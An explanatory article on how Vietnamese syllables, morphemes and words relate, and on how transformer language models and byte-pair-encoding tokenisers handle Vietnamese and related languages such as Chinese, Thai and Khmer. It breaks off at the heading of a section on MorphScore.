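# Tokenisation and the internal units of language models in Vietnamese and other syllable-based languages

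## Syllables, morphemes and words in Vietnamese, and how a language model reads text

Vietnamese is written with spaces between syllables, and nothing in the spelling shows which neighbouring syllables belong to the same word. For example, "Hà Nội là thủ đô của Việt Nam", a sentence meaning that Hanoi is Vietnam's capital, has eight syllables but, on the usual count, only five words: "Hà Nội" (Hanoi), "là" (is), "thủ đô" (capital), "của" (of) and "Việt Nam" (Vietnam). Because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, with added marks for vowels and tones, a reader used to European languages may mistake each syllable for a short word.

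A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict pieces of a text from the pieces before or around them. Before the model receives the Hanoi sentence, a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the string of letters into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole syllable, part of a syllable or a longer string. It is less clear what the model then does with the tokens. It may keep handling them more or less as they came, reassemble them into syllables, or build something that represents "thủ đô" as a whole. Researchers studying English can use spaces as a rough guide to where words end and check the model against them. Vietnamese has no such guide, and some linguists deny that it has any words of more than one syllable.

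### How Vietnamese builds words

In Vietnamese writing, a syllable is the letters between two spaces, such as "học". Vietnamese speakers call the spoken syllable a tiếng and its written form a chữ. Pham (2014), in *Visual Processing of Vietnamese Compound Words*, notes that traditional Vietnamese scholarship had these two terms and nothing comparable to "word". A morpheme is the smallest unit of a language that carries meaning, and in Vietnamese it is usually one syllable long. Computational linguists use "word" as a working term for a unit of one or more syllables that dictionaries list as one item. A compound is a word that joins morphemes with meanings of their own.

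"Là" and "của" in the Hanoi sentence are each a syllable, a morpheme and a word. "Thủ đô" is a two-syllable word, and speakers use neither syllable by itself. Rolf Noyer, in *Vietnamese 'Morphology' and the Definition of Word*, compares such syllables to the parts of English "astronaut". A reader can guess the meaning of "đô" because it recurs in "đô thị" (city), but Noyer's dictionary source gave no meaning for "thủ".

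Vietnamese is an isolating language, so its words have no endings for tense, number or person. The verb "đi" (go), for example, keeps the same form whatever the subject or time. Vietnamese therefore forms words mostly by putting morphemes side by side. *Vietnamese Words Are Not Constructed from Syllables*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, sets out the traditional account, which recognises three ways of forming a word. The first is to use a single morpheme as a word, as with "đi". The second is compounding, in which morphemes combine as equals or one modifies the other. "Quần" (trousers) and "áo" (shirt) are equals in "quần áo", which means clothes in general, while in "xe đạp" (bicycle), "đạp" (pedal) modifies the head, "xe" (vehicle). The third is reduplication, which repeats all or part of a morpheme's sound, as when "trắng" (white) becomes "trăng trắng" (whitish), or "đẹp" becomes "đẹp đẽ",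 both meaning beautiful.

Syllable order can change the meaning of a compound. "Học sinh" means "student", from "học" (study) and "sinh" (here, a person), while "sinh học" means "biology". *When Morphology Hides in Plain Sight* (Dinh, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lists more reversed pairs, including "nhà nước" (the state) and "nước nhà" (the homeland). People who work on Vietnamese text often cite the sentence "Học sinh học sinh học", "students study biology". Its five syllables are all either "học" or "sinh", and a reader has to group them into three words, "học sinh", "học" and "sinh học". A system that only counted the syllables would find three of one and two of the other, and would miss the word for "student".

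Most words in the Vietnamese vocabulary are such groupings. *A Fast and Accurate Vietnamese Word Segmenter* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) cites counts in which about 85% of word types have two or more syllables, while over 80% of syllable types are also words by themselves. Each type is counted once, however often it occurs. *Word segmentation of Vietnamese texts* (Dinh, Le and colleagues, 2008) reports 28,000 compounds in a dictionary of 35,000 words and estimates that Vietnamese has about 7,000 syllables. Noyer quotes a 1976 estimate that seven-tenths of dictionary entries have several syllables. These figures don't describe running text, where short words like "là" and "của" are frequent.

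Almost any Vietnamese syllable could be a word, yet most words are longer than a syllable, so a reader has to decide at nearly every space whether a word ends there. Computational linguists call this task word segmentation, and by convention they join the syllables of each word with underscores, as in "thủ_đô". Sometimes the same spelling can be segmented in more than one way. Le-Hong and Bui (2018), in *A Factoid Question Answering System for Vietnamese*, give the example of "chanh chua", which means sharp-tongued as one word and a sour lemon as two. In "thuộc địa bàn", the middle syllable can go with the one before it, giving "thuộc địa" (colony), or with the one after it, giving "địa bàn" (area). When Dinh, Le and colleagues compared three segmentation programs on newspaper text, most of the errors came from compounds that were missing from the dictionary, and true ambiguity was relatively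 rare.

### Where syllable and morpheme part

Vietnamese syllables usually correspond to morphemes, but some ordinary words are exceptions. "Xà phòng" (soap) comes from the French "savon". Vietnamese sound patterns required its two syllables, and neither has a meaning related to soap. "Phòng" by itself is the everyday word for a room. "Xà phòng" is therefore a single two-syllable morpheme by the definition above, as are "cà phê" (coffee) and "xi lanh" (cylinder).

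Some words other than loanwords also contain syllables with no clear meaning of their own. Speakers find no meaning in the parts of "bù nhìn" (puppet) or "bồ nông" (pelican). *Lexical descriptions for Vietnamese language processing* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2004) classes "bồ nông" as a compound whose make-up is no longer recognisable. The "đẽ" of "đẹp đẽ" means nothing alone and occurs only after "đẹp". In "xe cộ" (vehicles) and "chùa chiền" (pagodas), the meaning of the first syllable is clear but that of the second is obscure.

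Vietnamese linguists have tried to reconcile these exceptions with the rule that every syllable has a meaning. Đỗ Hữu Châu, whose account of word formation is a standard one, argued that "đẽ" brings only "đẹp đẽ" to mind, so it means the same as "đẹp". Nguyễn Thiện Giáp used evidence from dialect and history. He showed that "cộ" once meant a sledge without wheels that buffaloes and oxen dragged over wet ground in the southern delta, and that a folk song preserves "chiền" as a word for pagoda. He argued that the syllables of "bù nhìn" also had meanings, which speakers have since lost.

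This is persuasive as etymology but weaker as a description of the present language, because a meaning that no living speaker knows cannot help anyone understand a sentence. It also doesn't explain "xà phòng", which Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, who otherwise follow Giáp, have to treat as an irregular case. A language model trained on modern text is also unlikely to learn the "sledge" meaning of "cộ", because the syllable almost always appears after "xe".

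Reduplication can also produce syllables that no dictionary lists. Noyer describes a pattern, common in the north, in which speakers repeat a word, changing the final rhyme of the copy to "-iếc", to mean "and so on". For example, "học hiếc" means "studying and stuff". The pattern works even on the four-syllable word "pi ni xi lin" (penicillin), which becomes "pi ni xi lin pi ni xi liếc".

### Does Vietnamese have words?

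Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen sort Vietnamese linguists into two schools. Nguyễn Kim Thản and Đỗ Hữu Châu hold that speakers build words from morphemes, so the Hanoi sentence has eight morphemes and five words. Cao Xuân Hạo and Giáp hold that syllable, morpheme and word coincide, so the sentence has eight words. Giáp accepts that "thủ đô" has a fixed meaning, but he calls it a phrasal lexeme, a stored combination of words, and puts it in one class with idioms, proverbs and habitual phrases. He does so because he could find no line between a compound and an idiom, since both follow the same rules of combination and have meanings that a learner must memorise.

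Other accounts divide the dispute differently. Giáp, writing as Nguyễn (2024), distinguishes three positions in *Different Views on Identifying Vietnamese Words and Morphemes*. Nguyễn Tài Cẩn took the one-syllable morpheme as the basic unit, but counted a morpheme as a word only if it could stand alone. Hạo held that a syllable can be a word, a morpheme and even a phoneme (the unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another), a "Trinity" of roles. Most Vietnamese scholars, including Giáp, treat the word as the basic unit, though he thinks the majority identifies words inconsistently. Pham counts four theories. In three of them, words are normally monosyllabic, but the theories differ over exceptions such as loanwords and reduplications. The fourth, which freely accepts polysyllabic words, was the more popular when Pham wrote.

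Noyer (1998) set out tests for whether words are real units of grammar, since much of the debate could otherwise be about labels. If they are, several tests should identify the same stretches of speech as words. A word's meaning should not be predictable from its parts, its parts may combine in arbitrary ways, processes such as reduplication should apply inside it, and rules of sentence structure should not be able to split it. In Vietnamese these tests give conflicting results. "Vườn tược" (gardens) looks like a word, since "tược" occurs only with "vườn" (garden). Yet "take care of gardens" can be either "lo vườn tược" or "lo vườn lo tược", with the verb "lo" (take care of) repeated before each half, as if English allowed "I pick huckle and pick berries". "Nhà cửa" (a home, literally house and door) can be split in the same way.

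Other combinations, such as "xà phòng", "Hà Nội" and "ba ba" (tortoise), cannot be split. "Ống khói" (chimney, literally tube and smoke) can, but then it means only that someone has a tube and has smoke. Noyer argues that a pair can be split and keep its special meaning only if its halves have equal status and at least one of them is somewhat independent. One of his own examples does not fit this well. His informants accepted "cà phê" split by the adjectives for cool and cold as a disdainful way to refer to unwanted coffee, although "cà phê" is a loanword like "xà phòng". The main result still holds: a sequence that counts as one word by its meaning may count as two by its grammar. Noyer concludes that the boundary between word and phrase has no force in Vietnamese.

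Vietnamese words are no easier to identify by sound. In many languages each word carries one main stress, so a listener can count words by ear. For Vietnamese, Brunelle's *Stress and phrasal prominence in tone languages* reports no consensus on the nature of word stress, or even on whether it exists.

Experiments with readers provide evidence for the other side. Pham timed Vietnamese speakers as they decided whether two-syllable strings were real words and, in a separate experiment, as they read compounds aloud. If readers assembled compounds from their syllables, syllable frequency should have strongly affected their speed. In the decision task, the frequency of the whole compound mattered most. In the reading-aloud experiment, which used 13,999 compounds, the frequency of the individual syllables had no significant effect on how soon readers began to speak. Pham takes this as evidence that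 Vietnamese readers store compounds whole, and that the word is more than a concept imported from Western grammar.

The large experiments each had only one participant, although a smaller one with several people gave nearly the same pattern for the decision task. The number of other compounds in which a syllable appears also affected response times, so the syllables mattered too. Pham also allows that a frequency effect for the whole compound might come from memory for which syllables tend to follow one another, in which case speakers would need no separate entry for the compound. The same doubt applies to language models, because they are trained to predict what comes next.

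Specialists outside Vietnam have also been sceptical of the word as a unit in Vietnamese. For *Words in Vietnamese*, a 2018 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Victor Mair asked colleagues what share of Vietnamese words has one syllable. Steve O'Harrow replied that he knew of no definition of the Vietnamese word that couldn't be accused of copying Indo-European models, and guessed that most of what people say in conversation consists of monosyllables. William Hannas said that words in general are artifacts of alphabets that use word spaces. O'Harrow also recalled that printers in the South joined syllables with hyphens for a long time. This practice, which has almost died out, depended on what each writer considered a word.

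People who build segmented corpora have to set their own rules for what counts as a word, because there is no agreed definition. The rules of Dinh, Le and colleagues count a combination as one word if its meaning does not follow from its parts, or if it is frequent enough to justify doing so. They also treat names, dates, numbers such as "ba mươi" (thirty) and linking phrases such as "bởi vì" (because of) as single units. Linguists at the Vietnam Lexicography Center applied these rules by hand to more than half a million words from the newspaper Tuổi Trẻ. "Frequent enough" is a matter of degree, and a different team could draw the line elsewhere without being wrong. A researcher who reports that a model has or has not found "the words" of Vietnamese is comparing it with a convention of this kind.

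### Chinese, Thai and Khmer

Of Vietnamese, Chinese, Thai and Khmer, only Vietnamese uses spaces to separate syllables, whereas most tokenisers treat a space as a word boundary. Chinese has no spaces between words, but each character stands for one syllable and usually one morpheme, so these smaller units are as easy to find as in Vietnamese. Thai is harder because several letters make up a syllable and, as Le-Hong and Bui note, spaces separate only phrases and sentences. A program therefore has to find the syllables first and then the words. Khmer, the language of Cambodia and a distant relative of Vietnamese, also has spaces between phrases but not between words.

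### How a language model processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of similar layers. For each token it receives from the tokeniser, the model looks up a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, in a table learned during training. If "sinh" is a token, it starts with the same vector in "học sinh" (student) as in "sinh học" (biology), apart from any position information the model adds. The layers then have to produce the difference in meaning.

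Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information from one position to another. From the vector at position i the model computes a query qᵢ, and from the vector at each position j a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, in each case by multiplying with a matrix that it has learned. The weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of components in each query and key vector, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the positions that position i can attend to, so the weights add up to one. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. If the query of "sinh" matches the key of "học", the value of "học" gets a large weight in the sum, and the vector at "sinh" can begin to represent the syllable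 as part of the word "học sinh" (student).

The attention formula gives no extra weight to syllables of the same word. Dinh, Vo and colleagues illustrate the risk with "nhà khảo cổ học đang khảo sát di tích" (the archaeologist is surveying the site). The syllable "khảo" occurs in the words for both archaeologist and survey, and in their illustration one "khảo" attends to the other.

In an encoder, a type of model for analysing finished texts, every position can draw on the whole sentence, whereas in a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. In a generative model, the vector at "học" therefore cannot depend on whether "sinh" comes next, so the model cannot represent "học sinh" as one unit before it reaches "sinh".

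The second part of a layer is a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by another matrix. No information passes between positions during this step, so the MLP cannot combine information from "học" and "sinh". After attention has combined it, the MLP can add what the model has learned to associate with the pair.

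In the standard design, both parts add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at each position changes step by step through the layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. If each syllable of the Hanoi sentence were one token, a model with twelve layers would produce 96 hidden states for it, eight after each layer. Statements about the units inside a model are about these vectors and need to specify the layer.

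Hidden states are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by eye, so researchers usually study them with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. To test whether a model represents Vietnamese word boundaries, they could run it on a segmented corpus and collect the hidden states from one layer. They would label each one by whether a word ends at that position, train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, that layer contains information about word boundaries in a form that is easy to extract. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information appears and where it fades.

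Such results need careful interpretation, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe can also succeed without the model having done anything to join syllables into words. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen cite earlier work on segmentation which found that word boundaries in Vietnamese depend more on which syllables are involved than on cues such as capital letters or position in the sentence. A probe could therefore score well by memorising which syllables tend to end words. A fair test compares the probe with one trained only on the starting vectors, or tries it on syllables absent from its training data.

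Probing studies give a rough picture of what the layers of BERT, an encoder that Google trained on English text, represent. Dinh, Vo and colleagues report that early layers hold more information about the surface of words and their parts, while later layers hold more about syntax and meaning, with considerable overlap. They rely on this picture in designing a Vietnamese model. But English has spaces between words and endings such as "-ed", and where BERT handles those is little direct evidence of where a model would join two free-standing syllables.

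### Fragment, syllable or word

Dinh, Vo and colleagues show a tokeniser's output for "Lập trình viên" (programmer), which is three syllables and, on the usual count, one word. The tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, a common method that builds a vocabulary by merging frequent neighbouring pieces of text. It splits this capitalised form into five tokens: "L", "ập", "trình", "vi" and "ên". Only "trình" is a whole syllable. The other four are fragments, or tokens smaller than a syllable, and none of them has a meaning that contributes to "programmer".

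A model could process these fragments as separate items through all its layers and predict from how they tend to occur together, without ever representing "viên". Or it could work with syllables, which in this word are also morphemes. At some layer, the hidden state at "ên" would then represent "viên", a person in some post or profession, and would resemble the hidden states for "viên" in "giáo viên" (teacher) and "sinh viên" (university student). If the model's unit is the word, the hidden state at "ên" should represent a programmer at some layer, and its resemblance to the hidden state for a teacher should owe more to meaning than to the shared syllable. These possibilities are compatible, since one layer may represent syllables and a later one words.

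The awkward words from earlier are useful here because they separate units that usually coincide. If a model represents text by syllable, its representation of "phòng" in "xà phòng" ("soap") should keep some trace of the meaning "room". If it combines syllables into larger units, that trace should disappear. "Xà phòng" is both a single morpheme and a single word, so it can't show which of the two those larger units are. To find out, researchers need compounds like "học sinh", in which each half has a meaning different from that of the whole.

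## How tokenisers cut Vietnamese text

Nearly every tokeniser in use splits text at spaces before doing anything else. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a two-syllable word such as "học sinh" (student) becomes at least two tokens, and more if the vocabulary lacks either syllable. Whether a token covers a whole syllable or only part of one depends largely on how much Vietnamese was in the text used to build the vocabulary.

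### Building "học" from pairs of letters

Almost all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a procedure with nothing to train, in which the same text always gives the same vocabulary. The designer supplies a sample of text and a target vocabulary size. The program splits the text into the smallest possible pieces, counts every pair of neighbouring pieces, and joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs. The joined piece enters the vocabulary as a new token. The program repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches the target size.

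The sentences "học sinh học sinh học" (students study biology) and "học sinh đọc" (students read) can illustrate this. In this small corpus, "học" occurs four times, "sinh" three times and "đọc" once. For now, we can treat letters as the smallest pieces and assume that a space only stops the letters on either side of it from joining.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
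| 1 | ọ + c | 5 | ọc |
| 2 | h + ọc | 4 | học |
| 3 | s + i | 3 | si |
| 4 | si + n | 3 | sin |
| 5 | sin + h | 3 | sinh |

The program merges "ọ" and "c" first because the pair occurs in both "học" and "đọc". At step 3 all the pairs inside "sinh" occur equally often, so the program takes the leftmost. After five merges the first sentence consists of five tokens, each a whole syllable. "Đọc" is still split into "đ" and "ọc", and "ọc" is a rhyme with no meaning.

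The tokeniser cuts a new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. In "chọc" (to poke), it joins "ọ" to "c" and then "h" to "ọc", which leaves the tokens "c" and "học". The second token is spelled like the syllable for "study", which is unrelated to "chọc". A vocabulary built from a large corpus would probably avoid this particular mistake, because "c" and "h" occur together so often in Vietnamese that they would merge early. Still, a token can have the same spelling as a morpheme without standing for it.

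Real tokenisers usually keep the space and attach it to the front of the syllable that follows. The syllable "học" at the start of a text is therefore a different token from "học" after a space, with a different starting vector. Capital letters have a similar effect, which probably explains why the tokeniser in the earlier example cut "Lập" into "L" and "ập". The capitalised form is rarer, and BPE treats "L" and "l" as unrelated symbols.

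### The space as a barrier

Pre-tokenisation splits a text into chunks before any merging. A short pattern-matching rule makes the splits, usually at spaces and punctuation, and no merge may cross from one chunk to the next. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026) point out in *Faster Superword Tokenization* that this restriction lets the program store each distinct chunk once, with a count, instead of keeping whole documents in memory.

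The barrier largely determines the tokens in advance, because no token can cross it. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that with BPE vocabularies of 40,960 tokens or more, well over 90% of the chunks in English text ended up as a single token. English chunks are words, so most English tokens are words too. Vietnamese chunks are syllables, so every token in Vietnamese text, apart from digits and punctuation, is a syllable or a fragment of one. The Hanoi sentence from the previous section therefore takes at least eight tokens, however large the vocabulary.

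Vietnamese has only about 7,000 syllables, so a tokeniser's vocabulary should run out of useful merges early. The figures in Wikilangs' *Vietnamese*, an automatically generated report on models of Vietnamese Wikipedia, fit this. Tokens averaged 3.65 characters with a vocabulary of 8,000 and 3.90 with one of 64,000, so the larger vocabulary shortened the text by only about 6%. In the sample sentences, common syllables such as "là" (is), "một" (one) and "loài" (species) were already single tokens at 8,000. Much of the later gain in these samples came from foreign names, such as "scutellata", part of a Latin species name, which became one token at 64,000.

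This corpus is unusual because it contains hundreds of thousands of near-identical articles about insects and plants. Their Latin names led the automatic analysis to list "-us" and "-is" among the productive suffixes of Vietnamese. Ordinary prose might give a different curve, but the ceiling would remain, since no token can be longer than a syllable. Liu and colleagues calculated that the corresponding ceiling for English, with a vocabulary containing every word in their text, was 4.68 bytes per token. Their BPE tokeniser reached 4.45 with 200,000 tokens.

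Chinese has no such barrier, because the usual splitting rules leave a run of Chinese characters in one chunk. The word 学生 (student) has the same two morphemes as "học sinh", which Vietnamese borrowed from Chinese, but BPE can merge 学生 into a single token if the pair is frequent enough. Liu and colleagues note that some tokens in the tokenisers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 cover several words or even a whole sentence. A Chinese model can thus receive "student" as one unit while a Vietnamese model must receive two, though there is no linguistic reason for the difference.

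### Bytes and diacritics

Most current tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent text in any script. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, while many Vietnamese letters take three. The letter "ọ", for example, is E1, BB and 8D in hexadecimal. In the small corpus above, BPE would have to join E1 to BB and then add 8D before it could build "ọc" and "học".

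The bytes E1 and BB also begin "ệ", "ứ" and dozens of other Vietnamese letters, so this pair is likely to merge early in any corpus with much Vietnamese. The resulting token is only part of a letter. If the corpus contained little Vietnamese, merging may stop around there, and the model then receives some letters split across tokens.

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows more than one way to store the same letter. "ệ" can be a single character, or a plain "e" followed by two separate characters, called combining marks, for the dot below and the circumflex. The two versions look the same on screen.

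| Form of "Việt" | Stored characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | V, i, ệ, t | 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Marks stored separately | V, i, e, dot below, circumflex, t | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 |

A mixed form, with a composed "ê" and a separate dot, takes seven bytes. A merge that joins the three bytes of "ệ" does not affect either of the longer forms, because neither contains those bytes.

The splitting rule can make this worse. Unicode puts combining marks in a different class from letters, and Schmidt and colleagues show that the rules for GPT-2 and GPT-4 define a word as a run of letters only. Both rules split "Việt" with separate marks into "Vie", the two marks, and "t". No merge can rejoin these pieces, so a syllable that could have been one token takes at least three. The GPT-4 rule also lets one non-letter character attach to the letters after it, so it splits "học" with a separate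 dot into "ho" (the Vietnamese word for "cough") and the dot followed by "c".

Newer rules avoid this. The GPT-4o rule, which Schmidt and colleagues reproduce in their 2026 paper, accepts combining marks as part of a word, so "Việt" stays in one chunk in either form. The two forms still have different bytes, so the model may receive different tokens for them. A tokeniser can remove the difference by first converting all text to composed letters, a step called normalisation. Some researchers object to normalisation because the original text usually cannot be recovered afterwards.

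Most modern Vietnamese text uses composed letters, so the problem is probably rare in ordinary use. It matters more in experiments. For example, a researcher who compares hidden states for "Việt" across two corpora needs to make sure both store the word the same way.

### How many tokens Vietnamese takes

Researchers often report tokens per word, but for Vietnamese that figure depends on how they define a word. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, therefore count the tokens in a fixed text instead. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, did the same to compare the tokenisers of several widely used models on web text. LFM2 and LFM2.5 in the table are successive versions of their own company's small model, built to run on phones and laptops. Each column sets the token count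 for Google's Gemma 3 to 100. The Vietnamese and Thai texts differ, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 100 | 100 |
| LFM2.5 | 128,000 | 102 | 125 |
| Qwen3 | 151,000 | 104 | 157 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 107 | 180 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 131,000 | 109 | 175 |
| LFM2 | 65,000 | 264 | 499 |

Five of the six tokenisers produce token counts within 9% of one another on Vietnamese, although the largest of their vocabularies is twice the size of the smallest. On unspaced Thai, the same five differ by as much as 80%. The most likely explanation is that all five have most of the common Vietnamese syllables as whole tokens and are close to the minimum of one token per syllable that spaces impose. If so, they produce only slightly more than one token per syllable, even counting punctuation and foreign names.

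LFM2 is far from that limit. Its designers built the vocabulary mainly for English, computer code and seven other languages, not including Vietnamese. GPT-4o's tokens cannot cross the space between two syllables, so it uses at least one token per syllable. LFM2 produced 2.46 times as many tokens for the same text, so it averaged at least 2.46 tokens per syllable. The statement that "Vietnamese models work on syllables" may thus be true of one model's input but not another's.

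Smith and colleagues turned the LFM2 tokeniser into the LFM2.5 one by keeping the old merges and learning more from multilingual text. This had a side effect that bears on what the model does with its tokens. Every new token was a sequence of old ones, so they could give it a starting vector by averaging:

E(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(tᵢ)

Here t₁ to t_N are the N old tokens that make up the new token t. With these averages in place, the model's score on a Vietnamese multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 35.8% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Smith and colleagues then trained only the vectors of the new tokens, and the score rose to 38.8%.

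Layers that had learned Vietnamese mostly from fragments could therefore work with longer tokens, provided that those tokens had the right vectors. Averaging the fragments' vectors did not produce the right ones, which is some reason to think that the layers do not simply add fragments together. This evidence is indirect, because nobody examined the hidden states and the model also uses the same table of vectors to choose its output. Further training of the whole model raised the score to 47.4%, but that training used much more multilingual text, so the gain cannot be attributed to the better tokeniser alone.

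### Khmer as the extreme case

The tokeniser of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, often splits a single Khmer character into more than one token. Agarwal and Gupta (2025), in *Languages Are Modalities*, ran the same sentence through it in three forms. The English version took 16 tokens, the Khmer version in Latin letters took 35, and the Khmer version in its own script took 104, or 1.7 per character. Each Khmer character takes three bytes, and the vocabulary evidently contains too few merges to combine many of these bytes.

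The gap for this sentence is larger than average, but Khmer still took about six times as many tokens as English across the full dataset. The same Khmer sentence written in Latin script takes a third of the tokens, so the script accounts for more of the gap than the language does. Vietnamese avoids most of this problem because it uses the Latin alphabet. Even if a tokeniser's training text includes little Vietnamese, it contains "h", "c", "inh" and "an" from other languages.

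Lack of Khmer text in the training data only partly explains Khmer's high token counts. Arnett and colleagues built separate BPE tokenisers for 97 languages, training each on 300 megabytes of text in its own language, and counted tokens on translations of the same sentences. Khmer was still among the seven languages with the highest counts at one vocabulary size or another. Vietnamese was in the sample but not among the seven. Retraining the tokenisers for those seven on translated text, to remove differences in subject matter, changed the counts by only about 1%. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences between languages much more.

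Khmer is written without spaces between words, but BPE still doesn't always produce whole-word tokens. A run of Khmer text without spaces is one long chunk, so BPE can build tokens for words or phrases, but it can also join the end of one character to the beginning of the next. Schmidt and colleagues cite a tokeniser trained only on Thai in which 42,831 tokens mixed whole characters with parts of others. Vietnamese spaces prevent tokens that join parts of two syllables, but they also prevent tokens that cover whole compounds.

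### Tokenisers that merge across spaces

Two methods from 2025 allow merges across spaces in a controlled way. SuperBPE, by Liu and colleagues, runs ordinary BPE until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, then lifts the ban on crossing spaces and continues merging. The second stage adds tokens of several words, called superwords, such as "by the way". If merges can cross spaces from the beginning, BPE often joins the end of one word to the start of the next, and it cannot undo these early mistakes.

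Liu and colleagues trained English models with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) that differed only in their tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The best SuperBPE model, which began forming tokens that cross spaces once its vocabulary reached 180,000, averaged 43.8% on 30 tasks, against 39.8% for ordinary BPE. It also needed 27% less computation to run, because the same text took fewer tokens. The gains were largest on multiple-choice questions. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the SuperBPE model scored 70.6%, against 77.0% for BPE. Starting to cross spaces at 80,000 packed the most text into each token but gave a smaller average gain.

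BoundlessBPE, from Schmidt and colleagues, has only one stage and a stricter rule, under which two neighbouring chunks may merge only if each is already a single token. "Of" and "the" can join once both are in the vocabulary, but a fragment of a word can never join the word next to it. At each step the program performs the most frequent permitted merge, whether inside a chunk or across a space. In an English vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, 31.3% of the merges crossed a space, and each token covered at least 19.7% more text than with the ordinary methods. Schmidt and colleagues did not train language models with this tokeniser.

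In Vietnamese, either method could make "học sinh" (student) one token, but the small corpus shows how syllables can also be grouped wrongly. Once "học" and "sinh" are tokens, "học" comes before "sinh" three times and "sinh" before "học" twice, so "học sinh" merges first. The tokeniser then works from left to right and cuts "học sinh học sinh học" into "học sinh", "học sinh" and "học", or "student, student, study". The correct grouping ends with "sinh học" (biology). With a large corpus, the tokeniser would have merges for both compounds, but it would still apply the more frequent one first, whatever the sentence meant.

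Frequent pairs are also often not compounds. According to Wikilangs, the five most common pairs of neighbouring syllables on Vietnamese Wikipedia are "là một" (is a), "chú thích" (note), "tham khảo" (reference), "một loài" (a species) and "trong họ" (in the family). Only the second and third are words. A tokeniser working from these counts would merge "là một" first, in 1.5 million places. This would leave few occurrences of "một loài" to merge, because "là" comes before 722,924 of its 728,551 occurrences. The tokeniser would then build "là một loài" (is a species) instead. A vocabulary from more varied text would contain fewer phrases about insects, but it would still mix compounds with fixed phrases and pairs of grammatical words, and rare compounds would still be split.

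The original BoundlessBPE also restricts merges across spaces to text made up of the unaccented letters a to z, spaces, apostrophes and underscores. "Tham gia" (to take part) and "ba ba" (tortoise) could therefore become single tokens, but "học sinh" could not, because of the dot under the "o". In their 2026 paper, Schmidt and colleagues replace this rule with one that accepts any single-token chunk containing a letter of any script, including accented Vietnamese syllables. They also cut the time needed to build a vocabulary on one gigabyte of text from 4.7 days of processor time to about ten minutes. For Chinese, Thai, Khmer and other scripts without spaces, their program can start with each character as its own chunk. It then merges frequent neighbouring Chinese characters in the same way as Vietnamese syllables.

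Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models*, do without merges altogether. They count frequent strings, including phrases, and then choose the cheapest way to cut each text. A token from position i to position j costs

c(i, j) = 1 + p(i, j) + ε

The 1 favours splits with fewer tokens. The penalty p is zero for whole words, whole phrases and pieces inside one word. It is 0.05 for a token that crosses a single boundary and includes an incomplete word, and infinite for longer tokens with incomplete words at their ends. The tiny term ε favours frequent tokens. Combining marks count as part of a word, and for Vietnamese the "words" in this rule would again be syllables.

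Processing the whole text before cutting it would not solve the problem of "học sinh học sinh học". If the vocabulary contains both "học sinh" and "sinh học", there are three ways to cut the sentence into three tokens, and none incurs a penalty. Only ε would separate them, and it depends on how common the tokens are overall, not on the sentence. In the English tests of Shi and colleagues, a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens packed 26% more text into each token than GPT-4o's tokeniser. Language models trained with this vocabulary performed about as well as models trained on BPE tokens. This makes it seem less likely that superwords generally produce the large improvement that Liu and colleagues reported.

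Arnett and colleagues built SuperBPE superword tokenisers for all 97 languages in their study, including Vietnamese. These were the first outside English. On average, they needed fewer tokens than ordinary BPE at every vocabulary size tested, and token counts differed less between languages. Vietnamese should benefit more than most languages because it has a space after every syllable. But Arnett and colleagues measured only the length of the tokenised text and trained no language models, while Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested their models in English. There appears to be no published test of whether superwords improve a Vietnamese language model or change how it represents compounds. Work on Vietnamese has mostly relied on an older method, joining the syllables of each word with underscores before tokenisation.

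## Tests of whether tokens that match morphemes help

A tokeniser that splits English "books" into "book" and "s" gives the model two meaningful pieces. The model can reuse what it has learned about "book" from other sentences and about "s" from thousands of other plurals. If the pieces are "boo" and "ks", the model has to learn separately what they mean together. Many researchers have therefore expected models to do better when tokens match morphemes. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, list thirteen studies that support this and a smaller number that found no benefit. The studies used different languages, models and tests, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit is general.

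### How MorphScore works

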